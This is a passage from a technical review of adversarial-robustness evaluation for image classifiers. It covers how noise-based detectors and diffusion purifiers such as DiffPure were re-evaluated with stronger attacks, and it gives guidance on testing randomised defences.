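The last row shows most clearly that high confidence can make an attack easier to detect. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 turns almost every pixel fully dark or fully bright at random, so the noisy copies contain very little of the image. Their average logits must then be nearly the same for every input, and differences in $D_i$ come almost entirely from the lead on the noise-free image. The detector is in effect testing only confidence, and it catches 96.9% of the $\kappa=50$ examples.

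The averaged attack did better than Hosseini and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the detector still performs well against it. At a noise level of 0.1, the detector caught only 3.6% of the adversarial examples, rising to 48.8% when they allowed 5% false positives. They kept $\kappa$ at 50 throughout. With a lower value, the loss would have stopped rewarding extra confidence on the noise-free image sooner, so the attack could have concentrated on the noisy copies. Testing a range of values might therefore have improved the attack considerably.

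### Copying the logits of ordinary images

The last column of the table comes from an attack without $\kappa$. Hosseini and colleagues first computed the average logits of unattacked images that the network assigns to the target class $t$, both without noise, $h_t$, and with noise, $h'_t$. They then minimised

$$0.25\,\|Z(x')-h_t\|_2+0.75\,\|Z(x'+\eta)-h'_t\|_2.$$

This loss sets a goal for all ten logits, with and without noise, while $\kappa$ sets one only for the lead of one logit over another. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at most 2.2% of the resulting examples, so it rejected them less often than it rejected unattacked images.

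Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector. They trained a small neural network to recognise adversarial examples from their logits with and without noise. It caught at least 97.8% of the $\kappa=50$ examples at 1% false positives, but at most 1.6% of the mimicry examples at 5% false positives. After they trained it on mimicry examples, it caught 62.7% of them. An attack that included the new detector's output in its loss reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those built against it.

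Tramèr and colleagues independently found a simpler version. Their attacker picks one unattacked image from another class and uses PGD to match its logits. They used Roth and colleagues' code and a budget of 8/255, at which Roth and colleagues had claimed 71.4% detection. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. The detector did worse with ten sources because it needed more lenient thresholds to keep false positives down. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new loss over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%.

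Averaging over the noise with the usual loss left detection at 71.4%, while changing the loss without averaging reduced it to 17%. The original defence-aware attack accounted for the randomness correctly but optimised the wrong objective.

### Stability and closeness together

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector designed to reject inputs whose classification is either too unstable or too stable. The first test rejects an input if Gaussian noise changes its class probabilities too much. The second runs a gradient attack on the input and rejects it if the attack takes too many steps to change the label. In one version of the second test, the attack must reach a particular other class, and in another, it can reach any other class.

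Ordinary images can pass both tests because a gradient attack can easily reach a nearby boundary that random noise rarely crosses. Suppose the boundary is flat, the nearest point on it is 0.3 away, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. For an ImageNet image with about 150,000 values, the noise has a total length of about 39. But it crosses the boundary only if its component in that direction exceeds 0.3, which happens just 0.1% of the time. A gradient attack moves straight towards the boundary, so it needs to travel only 0.3.

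Yu and colleagues argued that an adversarial example can't easily be both stable under noise and close to the boundary. An example with $\kappa=0$ is close to the boundary but unstable under noise. Raising $\kappa$ moves it deeper into the wrong class and makes it stable, but the gradient attack then needs more steps to move it out of that class.

They tested this with an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise and two for closeness to a boundary. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, which are often visible. The table gives ImageNet detection rates for two versions of the attack at two optimiser step sizes. Each column has its own thresholds, set to give 20% false positives.

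| Loss and step size | Noise test alone | Closeness test alone, chosen class | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

Larger steps got the examples past the noise test but made the closeness test far more effective. At both step sizes, the closeness test caught more of the Carlini-Wagner examples than of the cross-entropy ones. Yu and colleagues say the Carlini-Wagner examples need extra steps because the margin loss pushes images much further into the wrong class. They used a positive $\kappa$ but don't give its value alongside the results, so we can't tell from the table whether examples made with a smaller $\kappa$ would have passed both tests.

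The combined detector was a modest defence even by its designers' own measurements. In the worst case they found, it caught 49% of attacks on ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-10, while rejecting 20% of unattacked images. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 26.4% and 18.7%.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four-term loss was too complicated to optimise, and that the first term dominated the rest. They replaced it with a search along a line:

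1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example.
2. Take the image halfway between the original and this example, and run both tests on it.
3. If it is stable but too far from the boundary, try a point closer to the original. If it is close enough but unstable, try a point closer to the adversarial example.
4. Keep halving the interval until an image passes both tests. If an image fails both, start again from a new adversarial example.

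This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. Images that pass both tests therefore exist, but the original attack failed to find them. Cao and Gong's scaling attack on region-based classification also moved along a line, but outwards from a $\kappa=0$ example. Here the attacker starts deep inside the wrong class and moves back, which amounts to choosing a separate margin for each image.

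As implemented, the detector's gradient attack didn't take the sign of the gradient, which may have made the detector weaker. The attack's steps were tiny where the network was confident and much larger near a boundary, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think standard PGD steps would probably have made the defence more effective, but they didn't test this.

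### Choosing kappa and the loss

If a detector rejects inputs whose margin is too small or too large, a sweep over $\kappa$ can be misleading when the tested values are too far apart. In the earlier model, noise lowers the margin by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the detector rejects an input if more than 1% of its noisy copies change label, or if its margin without noise is above 8, which is rare for unattacked images.

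| $\kappa$ | Noisy copies that keep the wrong label | Lead above 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | No | Rejected |
| 2 | 69% | No | Rejected |
| 5 | over 99.9% | No | Accepted |
| 20 | over 99.9% | Yes | Rejected |

The attack beats this detector at every $\kappa$ between about 3.8 and 8, but an evaluator who tried only 0, 2 and 20 would report perfect detection. The evaluator should therefore first measure the leads of unattacked images, then test several values of $\kappa$ within that range. The attack counts as successful on an image if any of those values produces an example that the detector accepts on fresh noise.

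Sweeping $\kappa$ isn't enough when the detector checks something that $\kappa$ doesn't control, such as the drop in the logits under noise. The attacker then has to include that quantity in the loss or copy it from unattacked images. Relying on confidence instead can require much more distortion, as it did with mean blur, a deterministic defence that Carlini and Wagner also tested. Blurring corrected 80% of low-confidence examples, and high-confidence examples needed three times the distortion to stay adversarial after blurring. When Carlini and Wagner included the blur in the network they attacked, the required distortion didn't increase.

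An attacker can also waste part of the budget on raising the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that has a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class and ignores how confident the classifier is. Their attack raised the target class's lead only to a small positive $\kappa$, to keep the wrong label from being too fragile, and used the rest of the budget on that class's detector. At a 5% false-positive rate, this reduced robust accuracy to 11%, from the 30% measured in the original evaluation.

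Tramèr and colleagues expect copying logits to fail if the classifier behind Roth and colleagues' detector is adversarially trained, because small perturbations can't easily make such a network produce the logits of an image from another class. They leave open how well the detector would work in that case, and suggest an attack that includes the confidence term $s_2$ directly in its loss.

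## Purifying images with diffusion models

A purifier tries to repair suspicious images, whereas a detector rejects them. The purifier passes every input through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, which is meant to keep the image's content and remove the perturbation. An ordinary classifier then labels the output. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model. In the paper's tests, it beat the best adversarially trained networks, with about 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Better attacks have since reduced that to 42–48% when the attacker gets one try, and to much less when the attacker can keep trying.

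### How purification works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. DiffPure runs this process only part of the way, to a time $t^*$ between 0 (the image) and 1 (pure noise). The first stage adds the noise in one go:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.9 under the usual noise schedule. With pixel values scaled from $-1$ to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by only 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth as much.

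The second stage removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the diffusion network estimates which direction would make the noisy image more like a real one. The process then moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. DiffPure takes 100 of these steps on CIFAR-10.

Nie and colleagues proved that unattacked and attacked images become statistically more alike as the first stage adds noise. They also proved an upper limit on how far the purified image can be from the original, which grows with $t^*$. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the content. The classifier's accuracy on purified images does not follow from either theorem.

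Randomised smoothing can certify a vote over many purified copies of an image, but only within a small $L_2$ radius. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, DiffPure's noise has a $\sigma$ of about 0.17, so the certified radius would be about 0.4 even if 99% of the copies agreed. The $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ distance of up to about 1.7. The evidence for most of DiffPure's claimed robustness is therefore only that the attacks tried against it failed.

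### Why the attack is difficult

*DiffAttack* (2023), which proposes an attack on these defences, lists three obstacles: vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory that backpropagation needs, and randomness. All three come from the length of the computation. One CIFAR-10 prediction runs a large network 100 times in a row, with new random numbers at every step. Backpropagation normally stores the internal values of every run, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps.

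Designers of earlier purifiers had avoided the problem by using black-box attacks or BPDA, which here treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.4% under BPDA.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method for a stronger test. It solves a second differential equation that reconstructs the intermediate images in reverse order and computes the gradient along the way. Because the images aren't stored, memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps. But the result matches the true gradient only if the numerical errors stay small.

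They combined these gradients with AutoAttack, averaged over 20 draws, and tested 512 images from each dataset.

| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Classifier | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% |

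The CIFAR-10 figure was more than five points above that of the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data.

### Direct gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted that the adjoint gradients were reliable. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so in their alternative the attacker builds a shortened copy of the purifier, called a surrogate process, and backpropagates through it directly. The defence still takes all its steps when it classifies the finished adversarial image.

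They ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The table also includes a version of the defence that adds random noise in the first stage but no more while removing it.

| Defence | Gradient | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| DiffPure | Through a 4-step copy | 62.9% |
| DiffPure | Through a 10-step copy | 50.1% |
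| DiffPure | Through a 20-step copy | 46.8% |
| No noise in the second stage | Adjoint method | 70.5% |
| No noise in the second stage | Exact, through all 10 steps | 36.0% |

The last two rows are the cleanest test because they use the same defence, number of draws and number of PGD steps. Replacing the adjoint gradients with exact ones lowers accuracy by 34.5 points. DiffPure itself loses 27.5 points, even though the attack uses only a shortened, 20-step copy of the purifier. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a related defence, later attacked DiffPure with exact gradients through the whole purifier and the same numbers of steps and draws. It reports 45.8% accuracy, so the 20-step copy was an adequate substitute for the full purifier.

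The choice of attack also mattered. With gradients from the surrogate, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack for 100 steps and PGD for 200, which may explain part of the difference. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Nie and colleagues had already found cases where the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences did worse than the standard version.

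BPDA's estimates were even less accurate, and they could also conceal a design fault. GDMP, another diffusion defence, purifies the image four times and uses guidance, a term that pulls the result back towards the input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, its accuracy was about 75% with or without guidance, but under PGD with direct gradients it was 38.4% without guidance and 24.1% with it. Guidance evidently restores some of the attack by pulling the image back towards the attacked input.

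On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.7% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, two percentage points below the original figure. Limited compute restricted them to 20 PGD steps, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10, so the small difference is weak evidence that the original figure was sound.

### What one evaluation costs

Lee and Kim report that one experiment took almost ten days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The experiment used 200 PGD steps with 20 draws per step, and backpropagated through 30 runs of the diffusion network.

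An attack of that size computes 4,000 gradients per image, which takes 120,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network. By comparison, 20 steps of PGD on an ordinary classifier need 20 gradients. If the ten days covered the 512 images used in their other tests, each image took about 28 minutes, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take more than six months. Computing exact gradients through all 100 of DiffPure's steps would take roughly three times as long.

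Evaluators therefore use fewer images, steps or draws. With 512 images, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about four points either way, and with 256 images about six. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise, but a lead of one or two points over a rival defence means little. Cutting steps or draws does more harm than cutting images, because it biases the result in the defence's favour. A slow defence therefore appears more robust than it is, because attacking it properly takes too much compute.

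### Conflicting gradients and repeated attempts

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for an attack that needs fewer steps. They argue that EOT assumes that most draws share a weakness. If some purifications fail under one perturbation and others only under different ones, their gradients conflict, and the average gradient may not help attack any of them. They call this the gradient dilemma.

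DiffHammer purifies the current image ten times at each step. It estimates how likely each purification is to belong to the largest group that a single perturbation could fool, and gives the members of that group more weight. It then combines the ten gradients at the purifier's output and sends the result back through one representative purification, so it needs one long backward pass instead of ten. Computing all ten gradients exactly lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points on DiffPure but took about ten times as long.

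Wang and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, using ten draws per step and 150 steps spread over three restarts. The classifier was WideResNet-70-16, a larger network than the one Lee and Kim used in most of their tests. The table gives DiffPure's average accuracy over ten purifications and the share of images it classified correctly all ten times.

| Attack | Average of ten | Correct all ten times |
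|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA | 70.7% | 36.7% |
| DiffAttack | 57.6% | 33.8% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |

Requiring ten correct answers in a row lowers accuracy by 14 points even without an attack, and by 20 points under DiffHammer. The images differ a great deal in how likely they are to be classified correctly. If they all had the same 42.5% chance, almost none would be classified correctly in all ten independent attempts. Wang and colleagues found that 46% of the images were classified correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Since 23% were always classified correctly, about 31% were wrong every time.

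They justify the limit of ten with the example of a login system that blocks users after repeated failures, but a spam filter usually has no such limit.

### Errors in the attack code

An attacker with enough time can compute exact gradients without much memory. The usual method, checkpointing, stores only the partly purified image after each step. During the backward pass, it runs each step again to recover the internal values it needs, then discards them. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined earlier implementations of checkpointing and found faults in all of them.

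Some faults were small numerical mismatches between the forward and backward passes. A widely used library for these equations rounds the time values it passes to the network. If the backward pass doesn't round them the same way, it computes the gradient of a slightly different purifier. The backward pass must also reuse the forward pass's random numbers when a defence's guidance depends on them. Reusing them matters little in plain DiffPure, because noise that is only added to the image drops out of the gradient.

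Earlier attack code made a larger error in handling guidance. In a guided purifier, the input affects the output through the starting image and through the guidance at every step, but the code ignored the effect through guidance. Guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default.

A defence called MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so it depends entirely on this route. Its designers had reported about 92% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and used 128 draws for both the attack and classification, which reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 26% and 28%. Fewer than 5% of images were classified correctly after all 128 purifications.

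They also measured the effect of the corrections on DiffPure when it classifies a single purified image. Accuracy fell from the 62.1% reported in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* to 48.1%, even though the new attack took only ten steps. The drop is large, but Lee and Kim and *ADBM* had already found accuracies at least as low with longer attacks.

### Votes against single purifications

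Kassis and colleagues argue that a single purification is a poor basis for a decision and propose a majority vote over several purified copies of the image. They ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps on 256 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack averaged ten draws per step and the defence purified each image ten times. On ImageNet, the attack averaged 16 draws per step and the defence purified each image eight times. The perturbation budgets were again 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

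| Defence and classifier | No error in any purification | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 21.1% | 32.8% |

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the figure in the first column compares with 31.1% for PGD in Wang and colleagues' tests. (Kassis and colleagues' own table gives 36.9% for that earlier result, having swapped the PGD figures for DiffPure and GDMP.)

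They also reran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients. Against the vote, it left DiffPure at 38.3%, three images different from the ordinary attack, and it did clearly worse against GDMP. They conclude that its special weighting is unnecessary once the gradients are right. The evidence is less clear when the attacker needs only one success, because DiffHammer then left DiffPure at 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but 18 images out of 256 is more than chance would usually produce. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool, which is sensible when the attacker needs to fool only one.

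### Three reasons for the fall

These re-evaluations changed the gradients, the number of draws and the definition of success, often at the same time, though a few experiments varied only one of them. All figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instead of adjoint gradients, in PGD (Lee and Kim) | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| 20 draws per step instead of five, in DiffHammer (Wang and colleagues) | 44.0% | 41.1% |
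| Ten correct answers required instead of the average (Wang and colleagues) | 42.5% | 22.7% |

Better gradients made the largest difference, followed by repeated attempts. Quadrupling the number of draws lowered accuracy by only three points, although going from five draws to ten lowered a third diffusion-based defence's accuracy by 7.5 points in the same experiments. Once an attack has accurate gradients, using fewer than five draws might also make it noticeably weaker. But the usual advice for randomised defences, to average over more draws, would have done very little to correct DiffPure's original evaluation, because averaging draws of a wrong gradient still gives a wrong gradient.

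The third change, requiring ten correct answers, makes the task harder, so the resulting 22.7% isn't directly comparable with the original 70.6%. The other two changes, better gradients and more draws, show that a defence was always weaker than it looked.

### Stopping at the first success

The lowest figures may also be too low. Kassis and colleagues check ten purifications at every attack step and stop as soon as the attack succeeds. Over 100 steps, that gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances per image, not ten. Even if the attack makes no progress, an image that fails on 1% of draws will almost always fail at least once in 1,000 tries, but usually not in ten.

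Votes have the same weakness. If each purification of an image is wrong 30% of the time, a vote of ten has at least six wrong answers only 5% of the time. But if such a vote is checked at each of 100 steps, the chance that it goes wrong at least once is about 99%.

Counting a lucky draw as the result makes the defence look too weak, whereas lucky draws in the Carlini-Wagner results for learned noise made the defences look too strong. The algorithm printed in *DiffHammer* also returns the lowest accuracy found at any step. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that each check uses purifications the attack hasn't seen, but taking the minimum over 150 checks still selects for lucky draws.

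Neither paper's figures allow a correction. Testing each finished image on ten new purifications would settle this and add very little computation to the attack. The averages and one-purification results from Lee and Kim and *ADBM* don't depend on this early stopping, so they are the safer guide to how DiffPure performs against one attempt.

### Smooth perturbations

Kassis and colleagues' most effective attack is a low-frequency attack, which spreads its changes smoothly over larger areas of the image. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, and the purifier's noise easily covers the resulting fine patterns. The low-frequency attack passes the image through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and it learns separate weights for every pixel. It limits LPIPS rather than the change in pixel values. LPIPS is a distance that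 compares the internal features of a neural network and is meant to reflect what people notice. The limit is 0.05, a threshold taken from earlier work.

When the attack used 128 draws and the defence took a vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%. On ImageNet, with fewer draws, it fell to 0% with all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier didn't help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%.

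These results can't replace the $L_\infty$ figures, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues say that smooth changes permit larger perturbations. The results do undermine one of the main attractions of purification, that it needs no knowledge of the attack. Nie and colleagues had reported 55% accuracy against StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on $L_\infty$ adversarial examples. They had measured the 55% with the adjoint gradients too.

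Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Purification is supposed to return any input to the set of natural images, but the purifying network is as open to manipulation as a classifier. An attacker who computes gradients through the purifier can steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem formalises this for an attacker with accurate gradients, but it doesn't establish how large the perturbation has to be, which determines robust accuracy.

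### What survives

No published attack within the standard budgets has removed all of DiffPure's robustness. The lowest accuracy under attack for a vote of ten on CIFAR-10 is 38.3%, and the ImageNet votes kept about 30% to 33%. An undefended classifier would score close to zero. If stopping at the first success exaggerated the damage, the true accuracies against these attacks are higher.

Voting seems to protect mainly against repeated attempts. A vote of ten purifications was about 39% accurate under attack, slightly less than the 42.5% average for single purifications in Wang and colleagues' tests. Lee and Kim found that combining up to 40 purifications raised ordinary accuracy by as much as eight points but left accuracy under attack about the same. Kassis and colleagues report that larger votes were more robust, but a vote of ten already takes 1,000 runs of the diffusion network per image.

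It is harder to establish whether the randomness contributes anything. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure had 70.6% accuracy, against 39.9% for a version that adds no noise in the second stage, and they attributed the 31-point gap to the randomness. With better gradients, the gap shrank to 11 points in Lee and Kim's PGD tests and to less than five in *ADBM* (45.8% against 41.2%). When Lee and Kim doubled $t^*$ and used five denoising steps, the version without noise in the second stage was about one point ahead. Most of the original gap therefore came from the attack's difficulties with random steps. Both versions add noise in the first stage, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that noise.

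*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* treats randomness as the main source of the defence's strength. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) separates the robustness that remains when the random numbers are fixed from the robustness that arises because fresh random numbers make the attack harder. Lucas and colleagues had earlier found both kinds when they fixed the noise of a diffusion defence.

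Adversarial training remains the stronger defence within the perturbation budget it was trained for. In Lee and Kim's tests, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 had 70% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 51% for DiffPure with the same architecture. Combining the two defences was worse than adversarial training alone, with one adversarially trained network scoring 69.0% by itself and 58.2% behind a purifier. Wang and colleagues found the same for most of the combinations they tested.

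Designers have kept improving the purifiers. Lee and Kim raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on the smaller network from 46.8% to 55.8% by purifying each image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and combining ten such runs. Their attack computed gradients through shortened copies of the purification process, so exact gradients might lower the figure. Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping a purifier's random dynamics private, which would be legitimate if the secret were a replaceable key rather than the design.

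The most recent test, *TARO* (2026), repeats the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 draws per step. Under this attack, a newer version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step purifier both had 0.0% accuracy. The purifier that *TARO* proposes kept substantially more accuracy, both under direct attack and on examples transferred from DiffPure. The transferred examples are the easier test because they were built to fool DiffPure. The direct attack averaged over far fewer draws than the 128 that Kassis and colleagues used on the same dataset, and nobody outside the project appears to have attacked the new purifier yet.

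## How to test a randomised defence

A planned evaluation changes one thing at a time, unlike the re-evaluations of DiffPure, which often changed several at once. It starts from a precise claim, attacks the simplest version of the defence, and then adds the randomness and the attacks that need more compute.

### State the claim first

A robustness claim must specify the distance measure, the perturbation budget, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. For a randomised defence, it must also specify whether accuracy is measured over one random draw, a vote over several draws or repeated attempts.

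The purpose of the defence helps to decide whether to report accuracy over many attempts or average accuracy over random draws. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study robustness: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine learning is from human ability. A spammer can try again, so the designer of a spam filter should report accuracy over many attempts. A researcher comparing training methods may learn more from the average.

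Carlini and colleagues also require an attack to stay within the limits of the claim it tests. If the claim is that a defence resists $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, examples found under a different limit may be interesting, but they don't refute it. The same is true of an example built with a high $\kappa$ and no limit on distance.

Within those limits, the attack has to suit the defence. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests with attacks that ignore the defence, and warn against default settings, which researchers chose for earlier defences. Setting $\kappa$ to zero is one such default. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their re-evaluations by reading the defence's paper for reasons why the defence might still fail. They reported the steps they took, in order, so that others could see how an attack develops.

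### Attack a deterministic version

If the network is fixed, an adversarial example that succeeds once will succeed every time, and the attack computes its gradients on the same network that will classify the image. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and testing a deterministic version of any defence that uses it. The simplest such version resets the random seed before each classification.

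Lucas and colleagues argue for deploying the fixed version because of the nag factor. If the randomised defence labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it labels it correctly on all $N$ repeated tries with probability $p^N$, while a version with one randomly chosen, fixed seed does so with probability $p$. Since $p^N\le p$, the fixed version does at least as well on average. Lucas and colleagues state the inequality as a guarantee for each image, but a version with a particular seed can mislabel an image every time.

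An attacker who knows the seed can also optimise against it, so Lucas and colleagues tested this separately. They made DiffPure cycle through a short list of seeds and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack's version of PGD. Accuracy was 67% with one seed and 83% with two, and with three or more it matched the original defence's 88%. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, because DiffPure with one seed kept 76% of its robustness.

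DiffPure's accuracy without an attack is about 89%, and this attack hardly lowered it for the random version. Better attacks later reduced it to 42–48% at the usual budget. If the budgets were comparable, this suggests that the fixed version's 67% was the better estimate of accuracy under attack. The 16-point rise from adding a second seed is also suspicious because, although a perturbation that must work on two noise patterns is harder to find, an attacker can average over two patterns exactly.

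An attack on one draw may exploit quirks of that draw, so the evaluator should also score its examples on others. Four combinations are useful:

| Attack built on | Scored on | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed draw | The same draw | Robustness of one deterministic network |
| One fixed draw | Fresh draws | Whether draws share their weaknesses |
| Noise switched off | Fresh draws | Whether noise-free gradients are a better guide |
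| New draws at every step | Fresh draws | Robustness of the full defence under EOT |

If adversarial examples built without noise fool the network more often than those built with EOT, the EOT result overstates the defence's robustness, as it did for activation pruning. None of these rows shows whether the noise adds robustness. Testing that requires a comparison with a separately trained network without noise, as in the tests of PNI.

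A deterministic version can also be checked without gradients. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six orthogonal directions in image space and classify a grid of points along them within the budget. They then run a random search and PGD in the same directions. If the grid contains adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

On *k*-winners-take-all, the defence with a discontinuous activation function, one run of PGD found 63% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92% and the grid found 98%. Twenty runs of PGD raised its share to 91% on the defended network, so restarts made up for most of the shortfall. The grid covers only six of 3,072 directions, yet with nine points per axis it already takes up to 531,441 classifications per image. With a randomised defence, the evaluator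 would have to repeat each classification many times.

### Add draws and steps until accuracy stops falling

No fixed number of draws suits every defence, so the evaluator should raise the draws per step and the number of steps, first separately and then together, until doubling either no longer lowers accuracy by more than the margin of error. Increasing only one can make a defence look more robust than it is. For example, Learn2Perturb kept 53% accuracy against a short attack with 80 draws per step, but only 20.5% against one with 100 steps.

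Accuracy can also stop falling because the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps when the step size is fixed, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 deterministic networks.

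These rules compare loss values from different steps. That is safe on a deterministic network, but on a randomised one the loss may rise only because of random variation. Unless the attack averages the loss values as well as the gradients, it can keep the wrong image or shrink its steps too early. This might be one reason why ordinary PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy almost 17 points further than AutoAttack did in Lee and Kim's tests.

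### Fix the budget, or sweep kappa and report the distance

A fixed-budget attack and a minimum-distortion attack approach the same limit from opposite sides. Let $M(\varepsilon)$ be the largest margin an attacker can reach within distance $\varepsilon$, and $D(\kappa)$ the smallest distance at which the margin can reach $\kappa$. Then

$$D(\kappa)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{exactly when}\quad M(\varepsilon)\ge\kappa.$$

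With perfect optimisation, a sweep over $\kappa$ and a sweep over $\varepsilon$ trace the same curve. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 logits, the best perturbation reduces that lead by 10 logits per unit of distance, and the defence's noise gives the lead a standard deviation of 1 logit.

| Attack | Distance | Average margin | Fresh draws fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa=0$ | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
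| Fixed budget of 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 84% |
| $\kappa=2$ | 0.60 | 2 | 98% |
| $\kappa=5$ | 0.90 | 5 | over 99.9% |

If the designer claims robustness up to a distance of 0.5, the attack with $\kappa=0$ makes the defence look too strong, while the attacks with $\kappa=2$ and $\kappa=5$ exceed that distance. PGD reaches the right margin without anyone choosing $\kappa$, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until it runs out of steps or distance budget. This has the same effect as a large $\kappa$, but within a set distance.

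PGD loses this advantage if the code stops at the first misclassification, and on a randomised defence such code also counts lucky draws as successes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes the opposite fault in four widely used software libraries, where PGD returns the last image it reaches even if that image fails and an earlier one succeeded. Returning the earlier image fixes this on a deterministic network, but on a randomised one it would again select lucky draws. A safer rule is to keep several images with a high average loss, classify each on a separate batch of draws, and return the one that is misclassified most often.

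Capping the margin can still help when the perturbation budget is fixed. Suppose the attack averages the margin over two draws. One perturbation produces margins of 10 and $-1$, so it fools only one draw. Another produces margins of 1 and 1, so it fools both. The first has the higher average, 4.5 compared with 1. If the loss caps each margin at 2, the averages become 0.5 and 1, and the attack selects the perturbation that fools both draws. A moderate $\kappa$, applied to each draw separately, stops the attack from using its budget on draws it has already fooled.

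### AutoAttack and its randomised version

The value of a logit difference depends on the scale of the logits, which makes $\kappa$ hard to compare between networks. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, removes the scale:

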